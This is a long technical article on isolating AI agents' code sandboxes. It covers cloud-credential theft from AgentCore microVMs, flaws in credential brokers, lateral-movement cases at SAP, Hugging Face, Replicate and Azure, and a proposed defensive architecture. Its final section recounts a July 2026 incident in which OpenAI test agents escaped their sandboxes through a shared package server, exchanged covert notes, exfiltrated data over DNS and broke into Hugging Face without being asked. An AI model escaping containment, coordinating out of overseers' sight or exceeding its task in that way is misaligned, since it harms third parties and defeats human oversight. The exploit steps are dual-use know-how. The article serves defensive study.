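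### What still works when the attacker can run code

Blocking internal addresses works against both forged requests and sandboxed code. MITRE ATT&CK recommends limiting access to the metadata service with a firewall on the machine itself. In a sandbox, that firewall has to be outside the code's control, and it should cover the container and IPv6 addresses as well as 169.254.169.254. Blocking these addresses can break software that gets its credentials from them, so the provider may have to supply credentials another way.

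A proxy or download tool should check the address again after every redirect, which would have stopped Krut's attack. This check doesn't help when sandboxed code contacts the metadata service directly, since there may be no proxy on that path.

Some of the usual advice for websites does little to protect a sandbox. SANS suggests that developers reject the metadata address in web form input and put a web application firewall in front of the site. A sandbox accepts whole programs, which can assemble the address while they run, so searching the user's input for it isn't a reliable defence.

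Providers should still require session tokens, because they take little effort to adopt and protect other software on the machine, such as an agent with an insecure web-fetching tool. But a customer choosing permissions for a code sandbox should assume that hostile code can get the token. Giving the role fewer permissions helps against all three attackers. If Capital One's firewall role had been unable to read the bank's files, the credentials Thompson obtained would not have let her copy the credit card applications.

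## Whether sandboxed code should hold cloud credentials

Suppose the company with the sales spreadsheet keeps five years of monthly sales files in its own S3 storage, and the user asks for the long-term trend. The script needs permission to read those files. The simplest solution is to give the sandbox an execution role that can read them. The script can then get temporary credentials from the metadata service, but so can any hostile code in the same sandbox.

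AWS treats it as normal for sandboxed code to hold cloud credentials. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, any code or person inside the microVM can get the credentials of the role the customer chose for it, so customers should limit that role to what the agent requires. AWS secures the microVM, and the customer is responsible for the code that runs with the role. Much of this is reasonable, because Amazon's ordinary virtual machines have worked this way for years and only the customer knows which files a job needs.

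Security researchers argue that sandboxed code differs from ordinary cloud software because outsiders can influence it. A company's web server runs a program that its own developers wrote and reviewed, whereas sandboxed code comes from a model that may be following instructions in a supplier's spreadsheet or on a stranger's web page. If anyone can influence the code, giving it a cloud role is much the same as giving that role to an attacker.

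AWS also advises that the role should have no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent. This works well against a dishonest employee, who gains nothing by stealing a role that can read only the files they can already read. It works less well against prompt injection, because an attacker who plants instructions in a web page has no privileges in the company's account, so stealing a role with any permissions would give them access they didn't have.

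### What Sonrai Security found in Sandbox mode

AWS's ready-made Code Interpreter comes without credentials, but customers can create custom interpreters that have their own role. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* points out that a person can submit code to an interpreter without going through an agent. Someone with few permissions could therefore run code in a custom interpreter to use its role's permissions.

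In September 2025, Sonrai Security tested whether Sandbox mode prevented this. *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that code in the sandbox could list S3 buckets but couldn't reach STS, the AWS service that issues temporary credentials and returns the caller's identity. The sandbox also blocked most other Amazon services, so a role with broad permissions looked fairly harmless there.

The researcher noticed that the sandboxed code was reaching S3 through ordinary requests, not through a folder that AWS had attached to the sandbox. The role's credentials therefore had to be available somewhere in the microVM, and the researcher found them in MMDS, Firecracker's metadata service.

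The only barrier was a text filter that rejected code containing the metadata service's address in its usual form or a standard part of the path to the data. The researcher wrote the request in a form the filter didn't recognise, read the credentials, and successfully used them to contact STS from outside the sandbox.

Filters that check code for forbidden phrases fail because a program can assemble the metadata service's address while it runs. A longer list of phrases wouldn't change that, and it would block more harmless programs, such as one that searches a company's logs for attacks on the service.

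The program printed the credentials, and AgentCore returned them as ordinary output to the person who had submitted the code. This worked without a network route out of the sandbox. An attacker who relies on prompt injection may not see the output and would then need another route, such as DNS lookups, which AWS had not yet blocked.

Sonrai Security reported the weak filter to AWS, which replied that access to MMDS was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for configuring their roles. AWS also published a new page explaining that even an isolated sandbox exposes its role's credentials, which helps customers who read it but doesn't make the credentials any harder to take.

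### Four components with the same weakness

Other AgentCore components work the same way as Code Interpreter. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* (2026) covers four components, each of which runs in a Firecracker microVM and gets its role's credentials from MMDS. BeyondTrust obtained the credentials from all four, using the version of MMDS that requires a token.

| Component | What it runs | Permission an attacker needs | Can run without a role |
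|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The customer's own agent | To run commands in the microVM | No |
| Harness | A ready-made agent, built on Runtime | To run commands in the microVM | No |
| Code Interpreter | Submitted code | To start a session and submit code | Yes |
| Custom Browser | A web browser that an agent controls | To start a session and control the browser | Yes |

For Runtime and Harness, the AWS permission InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand was enough on its own to expose the role. It lets the holder run commands as the microVM's administrator alongside the running agent. AWS provides it for routine jobs that don't need a model, such as running tests. Because the commands bypass the model, its training to refuse suspicious requests offers no protection, and the customer's other safeguards on the agent don't apply.

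The attacker in this case already has some access to the company's AWS account, perhaps through an employee's stolen login. They also have to know which agent to target, and the attack fails if the agent accepts only callers who sign in with web tokens instead of AWS identities. But the permission the attack requires is easy to grant by accident. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes it, so an administrator who uses that policy to let a colleague manage agents also lets that colleague take the agents' credentials.

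An attacker who uses an existing component gets whatever role it already has. An attacker who can also create a component and attach a role to it can choose a more powerful role. BeyondTrust therefore recommends checking who can attach roles as well as who can run commands.

Customers can avoid the problem in Code Interpreter and Custom Browser by not attaching a role. Runtime and Harness require a role, but an agent in Runtime can send the code it generates to a separate Code Interpreter that has none. The agent would read the sales files and pass them to the interpreter. A malicious script could still send those files out if the interpreter's network settings allowed it, but it couldn't use a role to read the rest of the company's storage.

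### When a credential leaves the sandbox

Stolen cloud credentials normally work from anywhere, as they did for Thompson, so a sandbox's network limits don't stop an attacker from using them elsewhere. In Sonrai Security's test, the sandbox could not reach STS, but this didn't matter once the credentials were on another computer. The role still had its other permissions, which the network limit had only made unusable from inside the sandbox.

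Temporary credentials limit how long a thief can use them. This protects the company if someone finds an old credential in a log months later, but is less useful against an attacker who acts immediately. For example, if a credential lasts an hour and the attacker copies files at 100 megabits, or 12.5 megabytes, a second, they can take

12.5 MB × 3,600 = 45,000 MB, or 45 GB.

That is more than Thompson copied from Capital One.

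Narrow permissions limit what someone who steals the credentials can do, whether they use them inside or outside the sandbox. If the role can only read the folder of sales files, the thief can't read the payroll or start new servers. But a general-purpose assistant may need sales files one day and customer records the next, so customers have a reason to give it a role that covers both.

A network condition limits where a credential works. In an AWS example, an application's temporary credential can reach the company's bucket only from an expected network, so a stolen copy fails anywhere else. Customers can place such conditions on their identities, which limits where the company's credentials work, or on their resources, which limits where requests for the company's data can come from.

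These conditions need careful setup. A rule that refused all requests from outside the customer's network could stop a program from saving an encrypted file in S3. To encrypt the file, S3 requests a key from another AWS service on the program's behalf, and AWS explains that this request comes from outside the customer's network. An AgentCore customer would presumably also have to use VPC mode, so that the sandbox's requests come from a network the customer controls.

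AWS describes a stricter condition for its ordinary virtual machines, where credentials work only from the machine that received them. That description doesn't cover AgentCore's microVMs.

With a network condition, the attacker has to send every request through the sandbox, so the sandbox's network limits apply to those requests again. But hostile code inside the sandbox can still use the credential. AWS says that network conditions don't reduce the need for detailed decisions about access. In the sales example, the condition would stop a thief from using the role on their own computer, but narrow permissions would still be needed to keep the script from opening the payroll.

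### Functions and links instead of a role

The company could instead keep the credential outside the sandbox and give the code only the result it needs. Sonrai Security recommends using fixed functions for this when an agent repeatedly needs the same kind of access.

Suppose a developer writes a function that returns total sales for a given region and month. The function runs outside the sandbox, with its own role. When the user asks about the trend, the agent sends the function's name, the region and the month to a gateway, a service that checks whether this agent may call the function with those values. AWS's *Security and access controls* describes policies that can check the caller, the conditions and the arguments of every call. If the policy allows the call, the function reads the files and returns a number, which the agent passes to the script.

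A hostile instruction can still make the agent request any total that the policy permits, but it can't turn the function into a tool for deleting files. That limit holds only if the function is narrow. A function that runs any database query it receives lets the attacker do nearly everything its role permits, and one that fetches any web address could reintroduce SSRF. AWS also warns that the gateway protects an agent only if callers can't reach the agent directly.

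The main drawback is that somebody has to write the functions in advance. People use a code sandbox largely because they can't predict their questions, and a user who wants sales by weekday can't get them from a function that returns only monthly totals.

A pre-signed link is more flexible because it gives the script a whole file to analyse. A trusted program outside the sandbox, with permission to read the sales files, creates a web address for one file with an expiry time. The address includes a signature, which the program computes with its secret key to cover the file, the expiry time and the type of request. The script receives the address but not the key. When the script opens the link, S3 checks the signature and the time before sending the file. Changing the file name in the address would make the signature invalid, and a link for reading can't be used for writing.

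Five years of monthly files would need 60 links. Hostile code could copy those 60 files or pass the links to someone else, who could use them until they expired. The code couldn't list the bucket or open any other file in it. Links take more work than a role because the trusted program has to decide which files the job needs, but software can create all 60 at once. For reading a known set of files, links seem clearly better than a role that can read the whole bucket.

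### How a credential broker works

Functions and links don't suit every job. A coding agent may need to use many features of GitHub or call a model provider hundreds of times, and these services expect a key with each request. A credential broker lets the code make these requests without holding the key.

Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how this works in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in virtual machines on developers' own computers. The developer stores the real key outside the sandbox, normally in the operating system's password store. The sandbox contains only a placeholder, which the agent's program sends in its request in place of the key. A proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks whether its destination matches a service whose key the developer has stored. If so, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

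Hosted sandboxes can use the same mechanism. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, uses a proxy outside the sandbox to add keys to matching requests. Developers can also let the sandboxed code use LangChain's own service with either the caller's current permissions or a specified set. The sandbox company Blaxel has a similar proxy, but Blaxel's *Proxy routing with secrets injection* describes it as a public preview not recommended for production use.

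Brokers are harder to use with AWS credentials. A program calling AWS normally signs each request with its secret key instead of sending the key, and the signature depends on what the request contains. A broker therefore has to compute a new signature for each request, rather than just replace a placeholder with the secret.

A broker is meant to stop hostile code from stealing the key, but the code can still use the key while the sandbox is running. It can send requests to GitHub, and the broker will add the developer's key to them. If the key allows changes to every project, the code can change every project unless the broker also checks what each request does. With a broker, though, the attacker loses access when the sandbox shuts down, and can't use the key from another computer, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply.

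### A broker that sent keys to the wrong server

This protection depends on the broker sending each key only to the right place. In November 2026, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs reported a flaw in how Docker Sandboxes did this. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, named after the flaw's public catalogue number, describes how a developer's approval of one destination could let the broker send the key to another.

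The flaw involved kits, packaged agent configurations that developers can download from third parties. A kit lists the services it needs and the domains that should receive each key. From version 0.43.0, released in September, Docker Sandboxes required the developer to approve a third-party kit's request and recorded the approved domains. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the software never read the recorded domains again. For each request, it checked only that the developer had approved the service, then sent the key to whatever domains the kit's current version listed.

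Kennedy tested this with a dummy key and a local test server. Kennedy approved the first version of the kit, which named only Anthropic's address. The second version, at the same download location, named the test server. Docker Sandboxes didn't prompt for approval again, and the proxy sent the dummy key to the test server in readable form. Deleting the sandbox didn't cancel the approval. A malicious kit could also add its own server to the network allowlist without a prompt, so the allowlist would not have stopped the key from leaving.

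As Docker had promised, the key never entered the sandbox, but it still reached the attacker's server. Microsoft's or Amazon's strongest virtual machine would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the trusted proxy outside it, which let whoever asked for the key also change where it was sent.

Thirteen built-in services, including Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google, shared the affected code, though Kennedy tested only Anthropic. Stored keys are available to every sandbox on the computer by default, so a thief could get a key that the developer also uses for other projects. When the flaw became public, nobody had reported a real attack.

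Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the broker now adds keys only to requests for approved destinations. Developers should also review their old approvals and replace any key that may have leaked, since updating Docker doesn't invalidate stolen keys.

Under the newest version of a standard severity scale, Docker rated the flaw 5.6 out of 10 and Kennedy rated it 6.9, partly because they disagreed about whether to count harm to the account that the key opens. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces Docker's description, in which Docker stresses that the developer had to have approved the service and then launched the modified kit. Those conditions make an attack harder, but developers often update software, and the developer had approved a different destination.

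Docker disclosed two other flaws in the same broker in October, according to stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*. In one, hostile code could add its own key to a request, and the broker would forward both that key and the developer's. Some services might then use the attacker's account and store the developer's data there, much as Claude's file service did in Rehberger's attack. In the other, the broker failed to recognise a login service if the code capitalised the service's name differently. If the user then completed the login, the service's reply could give the sandbox real access tokens.

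A broker therefore has to check the destination of every request, remove any keys that the code supplies, and keep new credentials out of the replies. Doing all of this correctly is difficult, and a mistake can expose several valuable keys at once. Even so, stealing a key through the November flaw required a malicious kit, an earlier approval and a bug that Docker could fix. In an AgentCore microVM with a role, any hostile code can read the credentials even when everything works as AWS intended.

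Docker also offers cloud sandboxes, which it says have their own stored credentials. Kennedy studied only the local product, and it is not known whether the cloud version ever had the same flaw.

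## Internal services, other agents and other customers

Code that takes over the sales sandbox might next try to reach the provider's log store, another customer's files or the same company's payroll agent. It can do this in two ways. If an internal network route leads to a service that accepts the connection, the code can use that service. If it has a cloud credential, it can send a request to the provider's control interface, which customers use to manage their storage, machines and agents.

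These two kinds of lateral movement need different defences. A firewall can block the route to a database, but it can't easily distinguish requests for the sales agent's stored conversations from requests for the payroll agent's, because both go to the same AWS address. Permissions can stop each agent from reading the other's conversations, but they don't protect a database that accepts anyone who connects.

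### Inside a Kubernetes cluster

Several AI providers run customers' code on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a cluster of machines called nodes. Each node runs pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network address. To start a pod, an operator sends a request to the API server, the cluster's control centre, which passes it to a program on one of the nodes. The API server also gives the cluster's stored passwords and keys to anyone with permission to read them. An attacker with administrator rights on the API server therefore controls every pod.

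Pods are often created and removed, so an internal DNS server tracks where each service is. A registry stores images, the packaged files from which containers start. Someone who can overwrite another customer's image can choose what code that customer runs next.

Unless the operator adds a network policy, any pod can normally connect to any other pod in the cluster. A service mesh can also restrict these connections. Istio, a widely used mesh, commonly places a proxy called a sidecar in each pod and redirects the pod's traffic through it. The sidecar can check which pod is at the other end of a connection and refuse the connection if the operator's rules don't allow it.

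A mesh can apply those rules only to traffic that goes through its proxies, and installing one doesn't add a password requirement to an internal service that lacks one. The sidecar also runs in the same pod as the code it is supposed to restrict. senyuuri considers this a weak boundary because a customer who can influence the pod's settings may be able to reach the proxy.

### What lay behind SAP's mesh

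AI Core, a service from the German business-software company SAP, lets companies train and run models on shared machines. *SAPwned*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers signed up as ordinary customers and submitted a training job, which started a pod running their code. At first, the Istio service mesh kept that code away from the internal network, acting as what SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments* calls "a sort of firewall".

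SAP checked every new pod and rejected dangerous settings, such as administrator rights, but it missed two. One let the customer's code see into the sidecar, where the researchers found a token for the mesh's central server. The other let them run their code under the same user ID as the sidecar. Istio doesn't redirect the sidecar's traffic, so it didn't redirect theirs either.

The researchers could now explore the internal network, where several services accepted requests from anyone who could reach them. A log service returned its settings, which included AWS keys to a store of logs from SAP's services and customers' pods. Six file shares asked for no credentials and held code and training data, sorted by customer number. A server for installing software exposed credentials that could read and overwrite the images in SAP's internal registry. It also accepted a package from the researchers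 that gave them administrator rights over the whole cluster.

Customers had stored keys to their own cloud accounts in AI Core, so the damage could have spread well beyond SAP. Wiz checked this with the keys in its own customer account, which let the researchers read its AWS storage, SAP database and Docker Hub images.

Wiz reported the findings on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first vulnerability on 16 February and replaced the relevant secrets, but twelve days later Wiz got around the fix with two new vulnerabilities. SAP had fixed everything by 15 May, and Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

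Wiz argues that better-protected internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. This seems right, since the mesh was the only obstacle that gave the researchers much trouble. The faulty settings let them onto the network, but they could take over the cluster only because the installation server accepted requests without authentication.

### Hugging Face's build machines

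Wiz had found similar weaknesses at Hugging Face, where users can upload AI models and try them on the company's machines. Files in one common model format can run code when loaded. Hugging Face scanned for dangerous files but still ran them, because many legitimate users relied on the format. Wiz uploaded a malicious model and gained control of a pod on Amazon's Kubernetes service.

From there the researchers could reach the underlying node's metadata service and assume the node's role. They used the role to get a token that authenticated them to the API server as the node, then listed the cluster's pods and obtained secrets. Wiz recommended requiring IMDSv2 with a hop limit, which would have prevented the researchers from getting the node's credentials.

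Like Amazon's service, some Azure Kubernetes clusters had a path from a pod to its node's privileges. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that code in a pod on these clusters could download the data used to set up the node. Before Microsoft fixed the flaw, an attacker could use that data to read every secret in the cluster, even without administrator rights inside the pod.

Wiz also tested Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small AI applications. A running application was quite well isolated, so the researchers tried running code while Hugging Face was still building the application. Code on the build machine could reach an internal registry shared with other customers and download or overwrite any image in it. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries. Providers that restrict their sandboxes carefully can easily overlook build machines, which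 also run customers' code.

Hugging Face said in 2024 that it had fixed all the issues Wiz found and had significantly segmented the areas where models run. It had also become a Wiz customer, so both companies had an interest in presenting the work as a success. Hugging Face suffered a separate intrusion in July 2026.

### Replicate's shared queue

Replicate, another company that runs customers' models, had restricted its pods more tightly. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports that the researchers' pod couldn't easily escape to the node and had no identity for contacting the API server. But the pod also held one of Replicate's own containers, and containers in the same pod share a network. The researchers' container had enough network privileges to monitor the other container's traffic.

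The neighbour had an unencrypted connection to a queue that carried many customers' requests and the models' answers. The researchers didn't have the queue's password, so they inserted their own messages into the neighbour's connection, which was already logged in. To avoid touching real customers' data, they tested this on a request from a second account of their own. They redirected the request's input and output to their server and showed that they could change the answer.

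A network policy between pods would not have stopped this, because the hostile container and its neighbour were in the same pod. Encrypting the connection from the neighbour's program to the queue probably would have. A service mesh might not have been enough, because a sidecar normally encrypts traffic only after receiving it from the program, so traffic between the two stays readable inside the pod.

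Wiz disclosed the problem in January 2024 and praised Replicate for fixing it quickly. In the conference talk *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben Sasson (2025) described reaching the queue again by escaping from the container and finding the queue's password on the node. Wiz had also found a flaw in Nvidia's software for giving containers access to graphics chips, and reported that at some cloud providers it allowed an attacker to take over an entire cluster shared by several tenants. Nvidia has fixed the flaw, but a provider that relies on containers alone has to expect more of this kind.

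### Tokens from the sandbox next door

Shared machines caused similar trouble before AI companies began renting out sandboxes. Microsoft's Azure Automation runs customers' scripts, for example to start and stop servers on a schedule. Each script ran in a sandbox, and one virtual machine could hold several customers' sandboxes.

A script often needs permission to manage its owner's cloud resources, so Azure ran an identity service on the same machine to give scripts access tokens. Each sandbox had its own copy of the service on its own port. Tsarimi found in December 2021 that a script could also contact neighbouring ports and get other customers' tokens from the services there (*AutoWarp*, 2022).

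Tsarimi, who worked for the cloud-security company Orca Security, ran the test once an hour and did not keep the tokens. Within days, the test had obtained tokens belonging to a telecommunications company, two car manufacturers, a banking conglomerate and several accounting firms. The permissions each customer had assigned determined what an attacker could have done with a token.

Tsarimi reported the flaw on 6 December, and Microsoft fixed it four days later. After the fix, each token request had to include a secret value that Azure placed in the settings of the sandbox entitled to that token. Azure's metadata service, by contrast, uses a fixed header that anyone can look up. Hostile code can read its own sandbox's secret, but can use it only to get tokens for that sandbox's identity. Microsoft's *Disclosure of Vulnerability in Azure Automation Managed Identity Tokens* (2022) says the company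 found no evidence that anyone had misused the tokens.

### After the container boundary failed

Azure Container Instances, which runs containers for customers who don't want to manage servers, had a stronger design. Microsoft assumed that a customer would eventually escape from a container, so it gave each customer a separate virtual machine as a node in a shared cluster. Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* describes one such cluster from 2021 with about 120 nodes and 100 customer pods.

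The researchers escaped from the container fairly easily because the software that ran it dated from 2016 and had known flaws. They reached the node but found no other customer's containers there. Their attempts to contact neighbouring nodes failed, probably because of a firewall. They then tried to exploit an old Kubernetes flaw that might have let them spread through the cluster, but Microsoft had already fixed it in its own components, so they were still confined to the node.

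The researchers could continue because Microsoft's own software sent a credential to the node. When a customer asked Azure to run a command in a container, an internal service known as the bridge forwarded the request to the customer's node and attached its own access token, which the node didn't require. Anyone holding this token could run commands in any pod in the cluster, including the API server's. The researchers asked Azure to run a command in their own container, received the token and used it to take control of the cluster.

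After Microsoft stopped the bridge from sending its token, Unit 42 found another route, using SSRF. The bridge looked up the node's address in a record that the node could edit, and never checked that the entry was a valid address. By changing the record, the researchers made the bridge run their command on the API server instead. Microsoft then added the check.

Microsoft found no unauthorised access to customer data, according to its *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerability in Azure Container Instances Service* (2021). It notified customers whose containers had run on the same clusters as the researchers' and advised them to revoke privileged credentials they had deployed before 31 August 2021. Palo Alto Networks' *What You Need to Know About Azurescape* says containers in customers' own virtual networks were also affected, so a private network did not protect them from an attacker who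 controlled the cluster.

Without the separate virtual machines, the researchers might have reached other customers as soon as they escaped from the container. But a virtual machine can't protect the rest of the cluster if the provider sends a powerful credential into it. Unit 42 advises providers to keep cluster credentials out of anything a customer might take over.

### One role for every agent in the account

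On Amazon's AgentCore, an agent could reach other agents through permissions alone. AWS offered a starter toolkit that let developers deploy an agent with very little setup by creating a runtime, a memory store, a place in a registry for the agent's image, and an execution role. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported that this role's permissions covered far more than the agent's own resources.

Each AWS permission specifies the resources it applies to, and a wildcard (an asterisk) covers all of them. The toolkit's role used wildcards in several places, so one agent's permissions extended to other agents in the same AWS account.

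| What the role could do | What it covered | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Download container images | Every repository in the account | Source code, settings and internal files |
| Read and change memories | Every agent's memory store | Past conversations, and influence over later ones |
| Run code in Code Interpreter | Every interpreter | The use of a more powerful interpreter's role |
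| Invoke agents | Every agent runtime | The use of another agent's tools and data |

If a company runs a sales agent and a payroll agent in one account, an attacker who takes over the sales agent may be able to reach the payroll agent's memory. The sales agent's role allows reading that memory, but only with its identifier, which contains a string of random characters. Unit 42 used the role's other permissions to download the other agent's image from the registry and found the identifier in a file inside. With the identifier, an attacker could copy the payroll agent's past conversations or add false ones.

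The same role could submit code to any Code Interpreter in the account. An interpreter uses its own role, so the attacker might find one that could read files the sales agent couldn't. The attacker could also send a request directly to the payroll agent and have it carry out the request with its own access.

Unit 42's attack stayed within one customer's AWS account, and the attacker first had to control one of that company's agents. Still, many companies would expect a breach of the sales agent to be confined to that agent. Each agent ran in its own microVM, and none of the steps required escaping it.

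In June, Torkura reproduced the whole chain with two test agents and all four kinds of permission (*AgentCore or AgentSore*, 2026). The attack itself took less than a minute. One request returned the second agent's conversation history, which included credentials and customer-support exchanges. Torkura also planted an instruction in the agent's memory. AgentCore turned it into a long-term record, so it could affect later sessions.

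The company might not notice the attack, because AWS's activity log doesn't by default record requests that read or change a memory, run an interpreter or invoke an agent. A customer can turn on that logging, but the log hides the content of a new memory, so it can show that somebody wrote to the payroll agent's memory but not what they wrote. Torkura's company, Mitigant, sells a service that runs this attack as a test, but anyone with an AWS account can check the logging defaults.

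Unit 42 had reported the role to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the toolkit's automatic roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. The advice is sound, but a developer with a working agent has little reason to replace its role. Roles that the toolkit has already created also keep their permissions until somebody changes them.

AWS now recommends a newer command-line tool in place of the toolkit. In June 2026, AWS said that tool's policies were also for development and testing. By December, the sample execution role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* listed no permissions for memories, interpreters or other agents. It still allowed the agent to download images from every repository in the account, although an agent normally needs only its own. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* shows how to restrict downloads to a single repository.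 Torkura suggests also keeping the memory identifier out of the image and supplying it when the agent starts.

Google, like Amazon, has made default roles too broad. According to senyuuri, Unit 42 found that the default identity for agents on Google's Vertex AI could read all of a customer's storage buckets and reach restricted Google repositories. Google recommended that customers replace the default with an identity of their own that has fewer permissions.

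### Where each defence breaks the chain

No single defence would have stopped all of these attacks. Each one blocks a particular step and leaves others open.

| Defence | Step it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse connections in both directions by default | Searching the internal network, as at SAP, or connecting to a neighbour's sandbox | Traffic between containers in one pod, as at Replicate |
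| No route from the sandbox to the API server | Using a stolen token from inside the pod, as at Hugging Face | An attacker on the node, which has to talk to the API server |
| Mutual authentication, in which both ends prove who they are | Using services that accept anyone, such as SAP's file shares | A valid identity with too many permissions |
| One narrow identity for each sandbox | Using the sales agent's role to read the payroll agent's memory | Whatever the sandbox's own role allows |
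| Separate accounts or clusters for each level of trust | Reaching more sensitive systems after taking over a whole cluster or account | Other systems at the same level |

Blocking connections in both directions matters because a provider may misconfigure the rules at one end. If the sandbox can't open connections and the database refuses connections from sandboxes, an attacker has to defeat both rules. Rules on incoming connections also protect the sandbox itself, as in the *Sandman* case.

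Internal services need permissions as well as authentication. If Hugging Face had required a login for its internal registry but given every build machine the same account, customers could still have overwritten one another's images. The registry has to identify which customer is connecting and limit that customer to their own images.

### A proposed design

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper proposes combining most of these defences in a reference architecture, a design that others can adapt, for running agents on Kubernetes. The paper analyses four attacks in theory but doesn't report any attacks on a working version of the system.

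The design is for agents that manage a company's own servers. Suppose an online shop's checkout page starts failing, and an agent plans to analyse logs with a script and then restart the checkout service.

The script runs in a fresh sandbox isolated by gVisor or its own virtual machine. The sandbox has no token for the cluster, no permissions there and normally no access to the internet. A hostile script would have to get around these limits before it could do what Wiz did at SAP or Hugging Face.

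The agent runs in a separate pod with its own identity. It can contact a DNS server, the AI model and a gateway, but it has no route to the API server. To restart the checkout service, it sends a request to the gateway, which checks the agent, the user, the tool and the exact arguments. An engineer then approves that particular restart. A tool server behind the gateway holds the credential and passes the request to the API server. The API server applies its own rules, so it would still reject a forbidden change if someone stole a token and bypassed the gateway. The agents, gateway and tool servers identify themselves to one another with certificates.

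The paper's sample network rules use Cilium, networking software that works on the node instead of inside the pod, so running code under a sidecar's user ID, as Wiz did at SAP, would not bypass them. An attacker who escaped to the node might still disable them, which is why the design also isolates hostile code more strongly than an ordinary container would.

One of the sample rules seems too permissive. It lets the agent's pod look up any domain name, although the pod can connect to only a few. Unless the DNS server refuses outside names, this allows the kind of DNS tunnelling that BeyondTrust demonstrated on AgentCore. The pod may contain logs and other private information, so an operator who copies the rule should also limit the lookups.

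The design takes more work on some clouds than on others. Podala Narasimha found that Google offers the most complete ready-made sandboxes for Kubernetes. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, customers have to install and update gVisor or the virtual-machine software themselves, and they need Cilium or an egress proxy to filter traffic by domain name. The paper recommends that a central team control which cloud role each agent receives on every cloud, because an agent that can edit its own settings might otherwise give itself a role with more permissions.

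The design keeps agents, tools and sandboxes in separate sections of a cluster, but it trusts the API server they share. This may be reasonable for one company's agents. It is riskier for a provider whose customers don't trust one another, because anyone who takes over the API server, as Unit 42 did at Azure, controls every section. Giving each customer a separate cluster would contain such a takeover, but the provider would have many more clusters to pay for and keep up to date. Azure already ran a few dozen clusters in each region in 2021, and the ones Unit 42 examined ran Kubernetes versions from 2017 and 2018.

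## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Running each piece of hostile code in its own sandbox gives less protection if all the sandboxes depend on one internet-connected server. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a shared package server to get out of their sandboxes and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which nobody had asked them to do.

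OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct internet access. The agents had to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server. Much like the package mirrors described earlier, Artifactory fetched packages from the public registries on request.

The Artifactory server let agents write files to it, unlike a read-only mirror. The sandbox's strict network rules didn't apply to requests that Artifactory made for an agent, so anyone who could misuse Artifactory also had its internet access.

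### From a note in May to an outage in July

The incident began during training on 8 May, two months before the intrusion, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't reach. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material for it, a form of server-side request forgery (SSRF). The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

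On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write to the server, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw to leave notes.

By 26 May, agents had used SSRF to reach the internet through Artifactory, relying partly on information from the notes. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team noticed the forbidden internet access and some of the messages, but agents kept using the server this way.

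In addition to Artifactory, some research jobs could use WebCache, which gave them filtered access to the web. On 26 May, agents in one of those jobs used it to find six leaked Hugging Face user tokens, create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small program that relayed their requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access to it. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was searching the research network for open services. Responders traced the search to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test. Eleven days after staff found this weak point in the network, agents used it to get out again.

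Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. While investigating the outage, responders found an unauthorised account, as well as programs that had been added to the server and could run commands on it. OpenAI took the server offline and built a new one. It also removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

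The replacement was also between the sandboxes and the internet. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents used a different flaw to reach an outside website again.

### Out through one sandbox and in through another

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine underneath its sandbox and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound filter blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, a shared server.

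At first the agents could apparently fetch web pages but not submit anything, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a reconstruction by outside researchers. The agents then combined several public web services, which let them run code and send data. Limiting request methods therefore does little unless the sandbox can reach only a short list of approved sites. The researchers also found that agents sent data out through DNS requests, as BeyondTrust had done in its test of Amazon's sandbox.

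The agents next took over an application that a customer was hosting on Modal, a cloud company. The application required no login, according to OpenAI. The agents gained full control of the customer's container and used it as a base for the rest of the attack. Modal said its isolation kept the agents inside that container, but this did not protect Hugging Face because the container could still connect to the internet.

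On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents used Hugging Face accounts to upload datasets that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing service. One flaw made a worker, a program that processes datasets, return local files containing credentials. The other let the agents run their own commands, and they eventually ran code on 41 workers.

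### What the 17,600 actions count

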